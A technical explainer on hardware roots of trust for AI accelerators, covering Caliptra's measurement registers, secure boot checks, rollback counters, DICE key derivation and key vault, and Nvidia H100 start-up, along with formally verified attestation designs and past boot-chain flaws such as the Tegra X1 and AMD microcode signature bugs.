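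NCC Group (2023), an outside security firm, reviewed an early version of Caliptra, and its goals included preventing attacks on the measurement of external firmware. It tested the open-source software and consulted the hardware design only when needed to understand the underlying logic, so the review is weak evidence about the register's own protections.

### From the register to the signature

An attacker who can change the register's value on its way to being signed doesn't need to tamper with the register itself. For example, if firmware passes the value to the engine that signs reports, an attacker who controls the firmware could have it read 60 and pass on 57. The engine would then put a valid signature on a false value. The hardware must therefore send the value from the register to the signing engine directly, without going through firmware.

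In Caliptra, one hardware function reads all 32 PCRs and hashes them together with a nonce:

PCR hash = H(PCR[0], PCR[1], …, PCR[31], nonce)

Another function signs the result with a key from slot 7 of the key vault. Firmware supplies the nonce and starts both functions, but it cannot substitute or omit a PCR value. It also cannot read the key, because the processor has no connection for reading keys from the vault. A verifier needs the nonce and all 32 PCR values (1,536 bytes) to check the signature.

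The hardware signs each hash only once, so every new signature requires a new reading of the registers. The signature covers the PCR values at the moment of that reading. If the device loads B a second later, the report is still valid but out of date.

When the hardware reads and signs the PCRs, B cannot misstate them even while it runs. This makes the path stronger than the previous section's path for PCR3, which was reliable only once the verifier had ruled out that B was running. The guarantee holds only if B cannot use the signing key for anything else. If B could have the same key sign a hash it chose, the verifier could not distinguish that signature from a signature of the real PCRs.

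### Recording the debug state

Chip makers build in a debug port so that engineers can stop a processor and inspect or change its memory. If the port is open, someone could let the chip measure and start version A, then use the port to replace A with B. The register would still hold A's measurement. The report must therefore include whether the port is open, or opening the port must remove the chip's ability to sign as a normal device.

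Caliptra records the debug setting in PCR0, and the certificate for the first mutable code carries a flag that marks an open debug port. The certificate has separate flags for chips that are still in manufacturing and for chips that have not yet received their secrets. When Caliptra enters debug mode, the hardware also clears the device's secrets and replaces them with default values published in the specification. Firmware then has to trigger a second clearing, in case a key calculation was under way during the first and stored its result afterwards.

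The port can open while the chip is running, but it can close only through a cold boot. Otherwise an engineer could plant B, close the port and return the chip to normal service with B still in memory. CHIPS Alliance leaves it to the company that builds Caliptra into a larger chip to enforce the cold boot and to make sure that Caliptra enters its insecure state whenever the larger chip enters a debug state. A wiring mistake by that company, or an attacker who electrically disturbs the debug signal, could undo the protection even if Caliptra itself has no fault.

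### Access control on the H100

Anyone can compare these rules with Caliptra's published circuits. Nvidia does not publish the specifications of the H100's control registers, so Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tested the registers' protection from outside. The host computer reaches the registers through BAR0, a 16-megabyte address range. The researchers wrote a program that imitates a malicious host and reads the whole range in 4,194,304 reads of four bytes each. They compared the GPU's normal mode with its confidential mode, which protects a customer's code and data from the host.

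| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |

About 333,000 fields returned a value in normal mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to a hardware firewall that Nvidia calls the BAR0 Decoupler. This is good evidence that the H100 restricts what its host can read.

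There is much less evidence about whether the host can change the registers, because the program only read the fields and never tried to write to them. A register that returns zero might still accept a write, and one with a visible value might be harmless because the host cannot change it. A zero also doesn't show that the firewall is protecting a register, since an address with no register behind it returns zero too.

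Nvidia says the remaining fields are open because the host needs some registers to manage the GPU. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it field by field. One of the 1,042 fields might report a temperature, and another might reveal something about a customer's workload. Nvidia's open-source drivers and tools mention only some of the registers, and Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain what the exposed ones do and why they are necessary. The scan also does not identify where the H100 stores its measurements or when that storage resets, so most of the guarantees in this section still depend on trusting Nvidia.

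### What formal verification has proved

Researchers with access to the circuits can go beyond testing and prove that a protection holds in every state the hardware can reach. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) proves this for VRASED, which adds attestation to the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller for simple devices such as utility meters.

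VRASED has no PCRs. Whenever a verifier sends a challenge, a routine in ROM calculates a keyed hash of the device's memory, using a secret key that the device shares with the verifier. The hardware has to keep all other software away from that key, much as it has to keep software from writing to a PCR. A small added circuit watches seven signals from the processor and resets the processor if it detects a violation. One of its rules reads:

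G { not (PC ∈ CR) and R_en and (D_addr ∈ KR) → reset }

G means "at all times". PC is the address of the current instruction, and CR is the region that contains the attestation routine. R_en is on when the processor reads memory, D_addr is the address it reads, and KR is the region that contains the key. So if any code outside the routine tries to read the key, the processor resets before it executes another instruction.

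Other rules correspond closely to the guarantees for a PCR. A reset must erase all traces of the key or make them inaccessible to ordinary software. The routine must run from its first instruction to its last without interruption, so that malware cannot jump into the middle of it or move around in memory to avoid the hash. The memory must not change while the routine hashes it, a condition that Caliptra's ROM failed to enforce.

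De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote each rule as a formula and used a model checker to test it against every reachable state of the circuit. They then used a theorem prover to show that the rules together imply that the routine's answer matches the memory as it was when the routine began, and that an attacker who controls all the ordinary software has only a negligible chance of producing a valid answer for memory contents the device did not have. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) builds on VRASED to prove that a device executed a particular piece of code.

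The work also exposed a mistake in SMART, an earlier attestation design. A processor keeps accepting interrupts for a short time after software tells it to stop, and an attacker could get at the secret key during that delay. SMART was designed on the assumption that the processor stops immediately.

The proof relies on five assumptions about the microcontroller, for example that its signals always show the true address of the current instruction. It also relies on two assumptions about the compiler, which the researchers had to trust because no verified compiler existed for such small processors. They imported an existing proof of the hash software and translated its guarantees into their own notation by hand. The proof does not cover physical attacks.

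*Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) tested how well such assumptions match real implementations of two designs with security proofs, VRASED and Sancus. It found more than sixteen points where the formal models differed from the implementations or left something out. The theorems can still be correct in such cases, but they describe a slightly different device from the one that was built.

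Malware that controls a device can leave a verified root of trust unused by discarding the verifier's request, and neither VRASED nor a PCR can prevent that. Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik (2021), in *GAROTA*, designed hardware for the same microcontroller that forces a trusted program to run when a chosen event occurs, such as a timer running out or a network message arriving. If anything interrupts the program, the device resets and runs it again before any other software. The researchers proved that the program will run, assuming the processor follows its specification, but left the user to check that the program itself is correct.

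All of these proofs concern processors that can address about 64 kilobytes of memory. A model checker has to cover every possible state, and the number of states grows so quickly with the size of a circuit that checking an entire GPU this way is unrealistic. A root of trust is a more manageable target. CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to occupy less than one square millimetre of a large chip, and some of its rules are simple enough to state in the same notation. The sticky lock, for example, needs only one line:

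G { lock → (lock W power_off) }

Here W means "unless and until", so the formula requires that a lock, once set, stays set unless the power goes off.

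## Secure boot: checking firmware against a stored reference

A protected register only records which firmware a chip runs. To block bad firmware, secure boot needs a reference value stored before the firmware is loaded, usually in fuses.

### Why the fuses hold the hash of a key

If the reference value stored in a chip's fuses were the hash of the approved firmware, the chip could run only that image. Any bug fix would change the hash, and because a fuse can't go back from 1 to 0, each new release would need another 384 unused fuses.

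Chip makers instead burn the hash of a public key into the chip's fuses. The maker signs each firmware release with the matching private key, and the chip runs any release with a valid signature. The maker can then release new firmware every month without changing the fuses.

The public key arrives with the firmware, so the chip only needs to store a hash of the key to check it. A public key for ML-DSA-87, one of the signature schemes in Caliptra, is 2,592 bytes and would fill 20,736 fuses, but its SHA-384 hash fills only 384. One hash can also cover a whole list of keys.

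However, the fuses no longer identify any particular firmware. Anyone who obtains the private key can sign firmware that every chip of that design will accept, and old releases with known flaws still have valid signatures. Secure boot therefore needs ways to revoke keys and reject old releases.

A secret key shared between the maker and the chip could also authenticate firmware, but Arm's *Platform Security Model 1.0* (2021) advises against it. If all devices held the same secret, an attacker who extracted it from one could sign firmware for the rest. Arm says that after a full signature check, the boot ROM can store the firmware's hash and check the firmware against it at later start-ups, which is quicker than checking the signature again. The hash must be stored where only the boot ROM can access it, in memory that can be rewritten when the firmware is updated.

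### Caliptra's checks in order

A Caliptra firmware package begins with a preamble, which holds public keys and signatures. A header, a table of contents and two firmware images follow. The images are the first mutable code and the runtime firmware.

The signatures cover only the header. The header contains the hash of the table of contents, which contains the hash of each image, so a signature on the header protects everything after it. CHIPS Alliance chose this layout to reduce the number of signature checks at start-up.

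The preamble is unsigned, so an attacker can put anything in it. The ROM must therefore verify that the keys are genuine before using them. It starts with the key descriptors, which list the hashes of all the keys the vendor may use.

| Check | What the ROM compares | What would pass without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Key descriptors | Their hash with the vendor hash in fuses | Firmware signed with an attacker's keys and packaged with descriptors that list them |
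| Active vendor keys | The hash of each key in use with its entry in the descriptors | Firmware signed with an attacker's keys and packaged with the genuine descriptors |
| Owner keys | Their hash with the owner hash in fuses, if there is one | Vendor-signed firmware that a stranger has signed as "owner" |
| Revocation bits | The number of each active key with the list of withdrawn keys in fuses | Firmware signed with a stolen key that the vendor has withdrawn |
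| Vendor signatures | The signatures with the header | Firmware that only the owner has signed |
| Owner signatures | The signatures with the header | Vendor-signed firmware that the owner has not approved |
| Table of contents | Its hash with the one in the header | Any firmware, listed in a new table of contents under a genuine header |
| Image digests | The hash of each image with the table of contents | Any code placed after a genuine header and table |
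| Security version number | The firmware's number with a counter in fuses | An old, genuine release with a known flaw |

Most of these checks form a chain from the fuses to the code, and if one is missing, an attacker can replace what comes after it. The revocation and version checks can reject a package even if all its hashes and signatures are correct.

The two Caliptra specifications give the last few steps in different orders. The main one puts the version number comparison last, while the ROM specification puts it before the images are hashed. The order doesn't affect which packages the chip accepts, because a package must pass every check.

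According to CHIPS Alliance, a chip whose life-cycle setting is still "unprovisioned" keeps booting even if the vendor hash doesn't match, and it skips the version check. This lets engineers use a chip whose fuses are still blank, but a chip that reached a customer in this state would run firmware signed by anyone.

If a check fails at a cold boot, Caliptra reports a fatal error and the rest of the chip must handle recovery. If a check fails during a hitless update, Caliptra keeps running its current firmware. A hitless update must also use the same vendor and owner keys as the last cold boot and leave the first mutable code unchanged.

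### Vendor and owner signatures

A vendor's signature protects a chip's owner from firmware written by strangers, but not from firmware the vendor signs. A cloud company may want to test each release before any of its accelerators can run it, or may worry that someone will steal the vendor's key. Caliptra lets the company burn the hash of its own keys into a second set of fuses, after which the chip requires signatures from both the vendor and the company. Someone who steals only the vendor's key then can't load firmware, and the company can't load modified firmware without the vendor's consent.

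The last field of the header belongs to the owner, and the vendor's signature does not cover it. The owner can therefore set its own validity dates for the certificates Caliptra issues without asking the vendor to sign again.

If the owner's fuses are blank, Caliptra accepts whatever owner keys come with the firmware at cold boot and requires the same keys for later updates. It also puts a hash of those keys in a certificate, so a remote verifier can see whose keys the chip accepted.

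Burning the owner's hash makes the chip harder to resell, because a second owner cannot replace the list of keys that the hash covers. An owner can still switch between keys on that list. In Caliptra 2.1, the ROM can instead receive an owner hash by command during start-up, and *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post by Bryankel (2025), lists ownership transfer among the new features. The protection then depends on the code that sends the command, since an attacker who controls that code can choose the owner.

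Vendors also need to be able to replace keys, for example when one is stolen. The Open Compute Project requires secure boot designs to support revoking or rotating the key that verifies signatures. Caliptra has room for four conventional (ECDSA) vendor keys, each with its own revocation fuse, so a vendor can move to a new key three times in the life of a chip. Revocation takes effect only on chips where someone has burned the fuse, so a chip that was in a warehouse when the vendor announced a theft will accept the stolen key until someone burns its fuse.

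### Old firmware with a valid signature

Suppose firmware with security version 3 has a flaw that exposes customers' data. The vendor fixes it in version 4, the owner installs the new version, and the chip's fuse counter moves to 4. An attacker with access to the server's storage then puts the version 3 image back.

The attacker has changed nothing in the image, so its signatures are valid and every hash matches. The ROM then applies one more rule:

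accept only if version of firmware ≥ value of fuse counter

The image's version number, 3, is lower than the counter's value, 4, so the chip rejects the image. The attacker can't relabel it as version 4, because the signatures protect the version number too. But if the counter had still been at 3, the flawed firmware would have started. Installing the fix therefore doesn't protect the chip from the old version until someone also advances the counter.

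Fuses are awkward for counting in binary because a burned fuse cannot be reset. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean clearing two bits. The nearest value the fuses could reach is 7 (111), and the chip would then reject versions 4, 5 and 6 as well. The usual solution is to burn one fuse per step, so that 3 is 0111 and 4 is 1111, but this uses up fuses quickly. Caliptra sets aside 128 bits for its firmware counter, and CHIPS Alliance requires room for at least 64 steps.

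A vendor that raised the security version every month would use up 64 steps in a little over five years, while one that raised it twice a year would take 32 years. CHIPS Alliance expects vendors to raise it sparingly, so many releases can share a security version and an owner can move back and forth among those releases.

Owners have good reasons to want to return to earlier firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that version 1.6.0 of the firmware for its eight-GPU Hopper systems could make a GPU drop off the bus during start-up in one mode, and recommends 1.7.0. A fault like that might only appear after an owner has updated thousands of machines. NVIDIA does not support downgrading these systems from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, and does not say whether a fuse enforces this.

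How long an owner can return to an older firmware version depends on what advances the counter. In one arrangement Arm describes, the boot ROM advances it as soon as a newer version has loaded successfully. This quickly stops attackers from loading the old version, but the owner can't go back to it either if the new one starts properly and fails a week later. Alternatively, a management service can send the device a message to advance the counter once the new version has been shown to work reliably. Both the owner and attackers can then use the old version for longer, and an attacker who blocks the message can keep it usable indefinitely. Arm also warns against setting the counter higher than the newest available image, because the device would then have no image it could start.

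CHIPS Alliance considers it critical for large cloud companies to have both strict rollback protection and a way to return to earlier firmware. Both are possible only until the counter advances, because the chip then rejects firmware below the new minimum version. Caliptra also has a fuse that permanently turns off the version check, for machines where another component controls which firmware the chip receives.

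Caliptra protects stored data separately. Its ROM derives a series of keys in which each version's key comes from the next version's key through a one-way function:

K_3 = F(K_4)

Version 4 firmware receives K_4 and can calculate K_3 from it, so it can read data that version 3 encrypted. Version 3 can't calculate K_4, so an owner or attacker who goes back to version 3 while the counter still allows it can't read data that version 4 encrypted with K_4.

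After a hitless update, the ROM supplies the key for the lowest version that has run since the last cold boot. A chip that started with version 3 and then moved to version 4 needs a cold boot before it can use K_4.

### Nvidia's start-up chain

Nvidia publishes much less about secure boot. Its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU runs only firmware Nvidia has signed and that hardware prevents changes to the firmware after it loads. The paper does not explain which processor checks which piece of firmware.

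The order comes from a reply on Nvidia's developer forum, in a thread about how SEC2 relates to the GPU's root of trust. For the H100, the reply gives it as "roughly":

external root of trust (if present) → FSP → GSP → SEC2

The last three are small processors on the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, the GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU, and SEC2 decrypts and checks data from the host.

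Gu and colleagues worked out more of the sequence by watching Nvidia's driver. Once the FSP has started securely, the driver places two pieces of GSP firmware in the host's unprotected memory. It sends the FSP the address of the smaller piece, its hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP copies this piece, checks the signature and lets it run. The smaller piece then copies the larger one into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.

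Copying before checking is the safe order and avoids the flaw in Caliptra's ROM described earlier. The public key comes from a host that may be hostile, so the FSP must compare it with a reference of its own. This check is harder to assess because Nvidia's white paper does not say where that reference is or how many keys it covers.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* supports much of this reconstruction. In its account, the driver waits for the FSP to finish its own secure boot, then sends a single message. The FSP then checks the first piece of GSP firmware, which loads the second. SEC2 has no part in that exchange, which fits with its place at the end of the forum's list.

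| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The external chip, where present, and the FSP's boot ROM check the FSP's firmware | Information from Nvidia that Gu and colleagues cite |
| The driver sends the FSP the location and signature of the GSP's firmware | Open driver code and the Linux documentation |
| The FSP checks the smaller piece, which loads the larger one | The Linux documentation, with details that Gu and colleagues reconstructed |
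| The GSP starts SEC2 | The forum only, since the handover takes place inside the GPU |
| From Blackwell on, SEC2 can also start the GSP | Inference by Gu and colleagues from driver code |

The Blackwell change is the least certain entry. Gu and colleagues interpret the new driver code as a sign that Nvidia is moving the early security work into SEC2, but a code path in a driver does not prove that a particular product uses it. Nvidia is unlikely to clarify this soon, because in another forum thread, *About CE and SEC2*, it describes SEC2 as an internal name that it does not document further.

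The GSP's firmware is usually bundled with the driver, so a host that installs an old driver also supplies old firmware with a valid signature. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that the GPU's confidential mode should resist, but they do not describe a version counter like Caliptra's. A customer can at least reject old versions by checking the attestation report.

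### Two checks that failed

In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, a chip for tablets and game consoles. The ROM's recovery mode accepted data over USB but did not properly check how much data a request would copy. A request for too much data overwrote the ROM's working memory, which let an attacker run code before the ROM had checked any signature.

The flaw violated assumption I_0 in Arbaugh's formula, that the first code to run is sound. The keys and the signature scheme were not at fault. Nvidia corrected the ROM in later chips, but no update could change the ROM in chips it had already sold. Those chips could be protected only by keeping attackers away from the USB port, which a console maker could not do because the attackers were its own customers.

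Arm advises keeping the boot ROM small and simple and leaving complicated work to a bootloader that the ROM checks and an update can fix. USB recovery is an example of complicated work, but a chip with no working bootloader needs some way to receive one. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a ROM that can accept patches. The OpenTitan designers expect the factory to install nearly all patches and treat patching in the field as a rare backup. Patching creates a new way to change the root of trust, so the ROM must verify patches as carefully as firmware. Even a correct ROM can fail if an attacker disturbs the chip's power supply during a check.

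The second failure was in the hash function. In 2025, Google researchers disclosed that they could make AMD processors accept forged microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. As in Caliptra, the public key came with the update, and the processor compared the key's hash with a stored value. But AMD had calculated the hash with CMAC, a function designed for two parties who share a secret key, and the CMAC key it used in several generations of processors was an example from a published standard.

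CMAC divides the data into blocks and processes them in turn with a cipher E and a key K:

x_i = E_K(x_{i−1} ⊕ m_i)

Here m_i is the current block, x_{i−1} is the previous result, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. CMAC also mixes a constant derived from K into the last block, but this makes no difference to someone who knows K. Such a person can run the cipher backwards. To obtain a chosen result T, they pick every block except the last and then calculate

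m_n = D_K(T) ⊕ x_{n−1}

where D_K is decryption with K. This is the same trick that let version B hide its measurement in the toy register.

The researchers used it to produce public keys with the same hash as AMD's until they found one whose private key they could work out. They then signed their own microcode with that private key. The attack required administrator rights on the machine, which a cloud operator has.

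AMD had assumed that nobody could find a second key with the same hash. As far as anyone knows, this is true of SHA-384, but CMAC never offered that protection. AMD fixed the check with an update that uses a stronger hash function. A processor loses its microcode updates when it powers off, so the start-up firmware has to install the fix every time, before an attacker can load anything else. Customers of AMD's confidential virtual machines can use attestation to check whether the fix is installed.

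### Post-quantum signatures

AMD could fix its check with an update. Caliptra's signature checks are in ROM and can't be changed, so the designers have to plan for algorithms that may fail during the life of the chip. The main concern is ECDSA, because a sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, which every firmware package contains. The hash in the fuses is much safer, since the best known quantum search would need about 2^192 steps to find other data that matches it.

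The Caliptra 2.1 ROM checks an ECDSA signature and then a post-quantum one, first for the vendor and then for the owner. A forger would have to break both schemes, so a flaw in the post-quantum scheme would not make the chip less secure than ECDSA alone would. Fuses select which of two post-quantum schemes the chip uses.

| | ECDSA (P-384) | LMS | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | 96 bytes | 48 bytes | 2,592 bytes |
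| Signature | 96 bytes | 1,620 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Vendor keys per chip | 4 | 32 | 4 |

LMS relies only on a hash function, which makes it the more conservative choice, but each key can produce only a limited number of signatures. Caliptra's version allows 2^15 = 32,768 per key, or about a million across the vendor's 32 keys, which is plenty for firmware releases.

The greater risk is that the vendor uses one of those signatures twice, because two different messages signed in the same position can let an attacker forge a signature on a third. The signing machine must keep a correct record of the positions it has used, even after someone restores it from a backup. CHIPS Alliance recommends spreading the keys over several secure signing devices in different places. ML-DSA has no such limit, but its keys and signatures are larger, and it depends on a newer mathematical problem.

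Bryankel reports that the complete Caliptra 2.1 subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of which are in the cryptographic accelerators and the circuits that store and move keys.

Older chips may not benefit from the LMS check, which CHIPS Alliance made optional in version 1.1 of the ROM specification. Under that version, a chip performs the check only if a particular fuse is set. Otherwise, it verifies firmware using ECDSA alone.

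## How a chip derives its identity and signing keys

A remote verifier cannot trust a register value by itself. Chip makers publish the correct values, so an operator running version B can look up the right one, 57, and send it with the verifier's nonce, even without an accelerator. The value is evidence only if it is signed with a key that one genuine chip holds and that the software under suspicion cannot misuse.

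The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a standard for producing a chip's identity and signing keys. A DICE chip calculates its keys at start-up from its own secret and the hashes of the code it is about to run, so the keys depend on the firmware.

### DICE step by step

Each chip has a long random number, its unique device secret, which is usually in fuses. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out what has to happen after every reset:

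1. Code under the maker's control, typically in boot ROM, hashes the first piece of firmware.
2. It combines this measurement with the device secret through a one-way function, which gives a new secret.
3. It shuts off access to the device secret until the next reset and erases any copies.
4. It hands the new secret to the firmware it has just measured and starts that firmware.

The new secret is called the compound device identifier (CDI) in the standard. The Trusted Computing Group allows the one-way function to be either a plain hash of the two values joined together or HMAC, a keyed hash that nobody can calculate without the key. HMAC protects the device secret better because a plain hash with the same algorithm gives only about half as many bits of security.

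Google's *Open Profile for DICE* notes that the same calculation can be repeated whenever one program hands over to the next. With S_0 as the device secret and L_1, L_2 and so on as the layers of firmware, the general rule is:

S_{i+1} = HMAC(S_i, H(L_{i+1}))

Each secret then feeds a key generator that always gives the same key pair for the same input, so the chip can recreate its private keys at every start-up instead of storing them. The private key for one layer signs a certificate containing the next layer's public key and measurement.

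The toy rule from the register examples can stand in for HMAC:

S_1 = (10S_0 + 3m + 7) mod 97

Here are the secrets that two chips would give to versions A, B and C, whose measurements are 5, 9 and 8:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with device secret 20 | 28 | 40 | 37 |
| Chip with device secret 21 | 38 | 50 | 47 |

All six secrets are different, so each belongs to one version on one chip.

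The toy rule fails here for the same reason as before. Version B on the first chip holds the secret 40 and has access to its own measurement, so it can solve 10S_0 + 34 ≡ 40 (mod 97) to recover the device secret, 20. It can then calculate version A's secret, 28, and impersonate A. With HMAC, there is no known practical way to recover the device secret from the new secret and the measurement.

### What modified firmware can sign

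Changing one byte of the firmware changes its hash, which changes the secret and key pair derived from it. If firmware A is replaced with a modified version B, B can still sign a message that identifies it as A. But the signature verifies only with B's public key, and the layer below put B's hash in the certificate for that key before B started. B cannot produce a valid certificate for itself containing A's hash because it doesn't have the lower layer's private key.

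An attacker who takes over version A while it is running can do more, because they can use A's key and its certificate is correct. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a leaked CDI may allow impersonation. The remedy is to fix the flaw that leaked it, which changes the firmware's hash and so automatically gives it new keys. Verifiers must then stop accepting the old version, or the attacker can still use the leaked secret.

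Keys that change with every update make a poor permanent identity. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020), a paper on recovering compromised devices, describes the usual solution for small devices. The first layer derives a DeviceID key and an alias key, and uses the DeviceID key to certify the alias key. It then erases its own secret and the DeviceID private key, leaving later software with only the alias key and the certificates. The first layer should rarely change, so DeviceID can stay the same for years.

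DICE does not measure the code that performs the first calculation. The 2024 standard lets the maker update that code through a secure process, and the update should normally leave the CDI unchanged. A customer would see the same keys before and after, so the maker's update process is part of the root of trust.

### The keys in Caliptra

Caliptra has four main identities. The first two don't depend on firmware at all.

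| Identity | What goes into it | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID, the initial device identity | Device secret | The vendor |
| LDevID, the local device identity | Device secret and random bits chosen by the owner | IDevID |
| FMC alias | LDevID's secret, the first mutable code, the security state and the owner's public key | LDevID |
| Runtime alias | The FMC's secret, the runtime firmware and its manifest | FMC alias |

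The last two rows follow the DICE formula. Leaving out the extra inputs, they are:

S_FMC = HMAC(S_LDevID, H(FMC))

S_RT = HMAC(S_FMC, H(runtime firmware))

Changing the runtime firmware changes only one of the chip's four identities, the runtime alias. Changing the FMC changes both the FMC alias and the runtime alias. The vendor signs only the IDevID certificate, so it doesn't have to issue new certificates to millions of chips after each update.

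The IDevID certificate expires on 31 December 9999, and CHIPS Alliance describes it as non-renewable. If the device secret leaks, nobody can give the chip a new IDevID.

### Derived keys and signed registers

A TPM instead signs its registers with a key that stays the same whatever software the computer runs, so one certificate is enough, and the registers can cover any number of components. The security of every report then depends on the hardware never letting the wrong software use that key. DICE needs less hardware, mainly a secret that the chip can block access to after reading it.

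A derived key reflects only the firmware that is running now. If a Caliptra chip is updated to firmware version B and then to version C without a restart, its runtime secret depends only on the first mutable code (FMC) secret and C's hash, so B shows up only in the cumulative register, PCR3.

Caliptra therefore combines the two. Its runtime firmware includes a service called the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), which derives further keys for other parts of the chip. CHIPS Alliance requires DPE to mix the value of PCR3 into each key and write it into the key's certificate. DPE lets a key be used only while the measurements in its certificate match the current state. A signature from that key over the verifier's nonce is then evidence that those measurements are up to date.

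Keys that change with the firmware also bring back the resealing problem described earlier. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* addresses this by specifying two key chains. The attestation chain uses the firmware's hash, so its keys change with each version. The sealing chain instead uses a tag from the firmware's signed manifest, and the tag can stay the same across approved updates. However, a flawed version with the same tag can unseal the same data.

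OpenTitan also derives its first key from more inputs than Caliptra does. Its inputs include a hash of the ROM, the debug state and a secret built into the chip's logic gates.

### The key vault

DICE would be of little use if firmware could copy the secrets out of the chip, so Caliptra keeps them in the key vault, which firmware cannot read. The vault has 24 slots of 512 bits each.

Firmware refers to keys by slot number. To derive the next secret, it tells the HMAC engine which slot holds the key, supplies the measurement, and names another slot for the result. The hardware copies the key into the engine and locks the engine's registers. While the key is loaded, the result can go only to the vault, and firmware cannot read it. Without this restriction, malicious firmware could have the engine calculate the next layer's secret and then read it.

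Each key also has a list of permitted uses, such as serving as an HMAC key or as the seed for an ECDSA key. The engine that generates the key stores this list with it, and firmware cannot change it afterwards. Each slot has one lock that prevents overwriting and another that prevents any engine from using the key. Once set, both locks hold until a reset.

CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker seeking Caliptra's most valuable secrets controls all the changeable code, including Caliptra's firmware. Such an attacker can use the vault to sign data with the runtime alias key, but cannot copy the key and use it on another machine. The small devices described in *The Lazarus Effect* give the alias private key to untrusted software, which could copy it.

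Later layers must also be unable to use earlier layers' secrets. The FMC gives the runtime firmware a secret, an alias key and a certificate of its own, but withholds S_FMC and the FMC alias key. If B were the runtime firmware and could use S_FMC, it could calculate HMAC(S_FMC, H(C)) and obtain C's keys. If it could use the FMC alias key, it could instead sign a certificate that identifies its own key as C's. B could do either without reading the secret involved, so hiding the contents of the slots isn't enough.

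### Certifying a chip at the factory

The chip derives all of these keys from the device secret and from measurements that are mostly public. If the chip's owner has added no random bits, anyone who knows the secret can run the DICE formulas on a laptop and calculate the chip's keys for any firmware version. The factory therefore has to create the secret without anyone keeping a copy.

CHIPS Alliance allows three ways to create the secret in Caliptra's subsystem mode. The chip can generate it with its own random number generator, the factory can supply a number from outside, or the chip can combine the two. Customers have to trust the factory to delete its copy if it supplies the secret, and they have to trust the generator if the chip makes its own, because a faulty generator could give many chips secrets that are easy to guess. The ROM sets up tests for such faults. By default, one of them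 fails if a wire from the generator carries the same bit 41 times in a row.

The fuses hold the secret in encrypted form. Only Caliptra's hardware has the decryption key, so reading the fuses under a microscope would not by itself reveal the secret. CHIPS Alliance's threat table describes the protection as a "class" key but also lists the key among assets unique to each chip, so it is unclear how widely chips share it. If a whole class shares the key, extracting it from one chip would weaken the protection on every chip in the class.

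The vendor then has to certify the chip's identity:

1. The factory puts the chip into its manufacturing state and sets a bit that requests an identity.
2. The ROM derives the IDevID key pair and writes a certificate signing request, which contains the public key.
3. The factory's equipment reads the request and sends it to the vendor's certificate authority, whose signing key is in a secure device.
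4. The authority signs the IDevID certificate.

Between the third and fourth steps, an impostor with access to the production line could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and request a certificate for it. If the authority signed the request, the impostor would have a vendor certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, and could then use software to report any firmware with a valid signature.

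The impostor holds the private key, so proving possession of it wouldn't expose the fraud. The authority needs evidence that the request came from inside a Caliptra chip. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 didn't fully solve this problem. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the requests, and CHIPS Alliance lists a dedicated HMAC key for them among that version's hardware changes. The authority must then trust whoever holds that key, and CHIPS Alliance's specification doesn't cover the factory's operational security.

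### Random bits from the owner

An owner can limit the damage if the factory secret has leaked. Caliptra has two more fuse slots, of 16 bytes each, which the owner can fill with random bits. At the next reset, the chip combines the random bits with the device secret to derive a new LDevID. An attacker who copied the device secret at the factory would have to guess at least 128 random bits to calculate the new LDevID.

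The owner still has to find out which LDevID is the real one. Normally the owner would check for IDevID's signature, but an attacker with the device secret can calculate the IDevID key and sign a false LDevID. CHIPS Alliance therefore requires the owner to register the chip through a process that a remote attacker cannot intercept, for example over a direct cable. After that, the owner should accept only the registered LDevID, even if another has a valid IDevID signature.

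The slots can be filled only once, so a second-hand buyer may find none left. The random bits don't protect against someone who reads the fuses after the owner has filled them, for example while the chip is away for repair. No general service exists for revoking the certificate of a compromised LDevID key, so the owner has to keep a list of acceptable certificates or revoke one further up the chain.

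LDevID protects a customer who rents the chip less than it protects the owner, because the customer must either trust the owner to say which LDevID is real or rely on IDevID, which offers no protection once the device secret has leaked. OpenTitan has a comparable owner seed but keeps it in flash memory and sets it when the chip's ownership changes, which suits resale better.

### A verified implementation

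A mistake in the first layer of a DICE device is expensive to correct. Even if the code isn't in ROM, fixing it changes the device's identity and invalidates the maker's certificate, so the maker may have to recall devices. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) therefore present DICE*, an implementation whose code they proved correct before anyone deployed it. It covers the first calculation and the layer that issues the certificates.

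They wrote DICE* in F*, a language in which a programmer states what the code must do and a computer checks the proof, and then translated it to C. The proofs establish that:

- the code calculates the CDI and the keys as its specification requires, and writes to no memory it shouldn't;
- it has no memory errors such as buffer overflows;
- its sequence of instructions and memory addresses doesn't depend on the secrets, so an attacker can't infer them from timing or from the processor's cache;
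- two different certificates never have the same encoding.

The last property matters because a verifier reads the firmware's hash from the certificate. If two certificates could share an encoding, an attacker might load malicious firmware and obtain a certificate that appeared to describe the good version.

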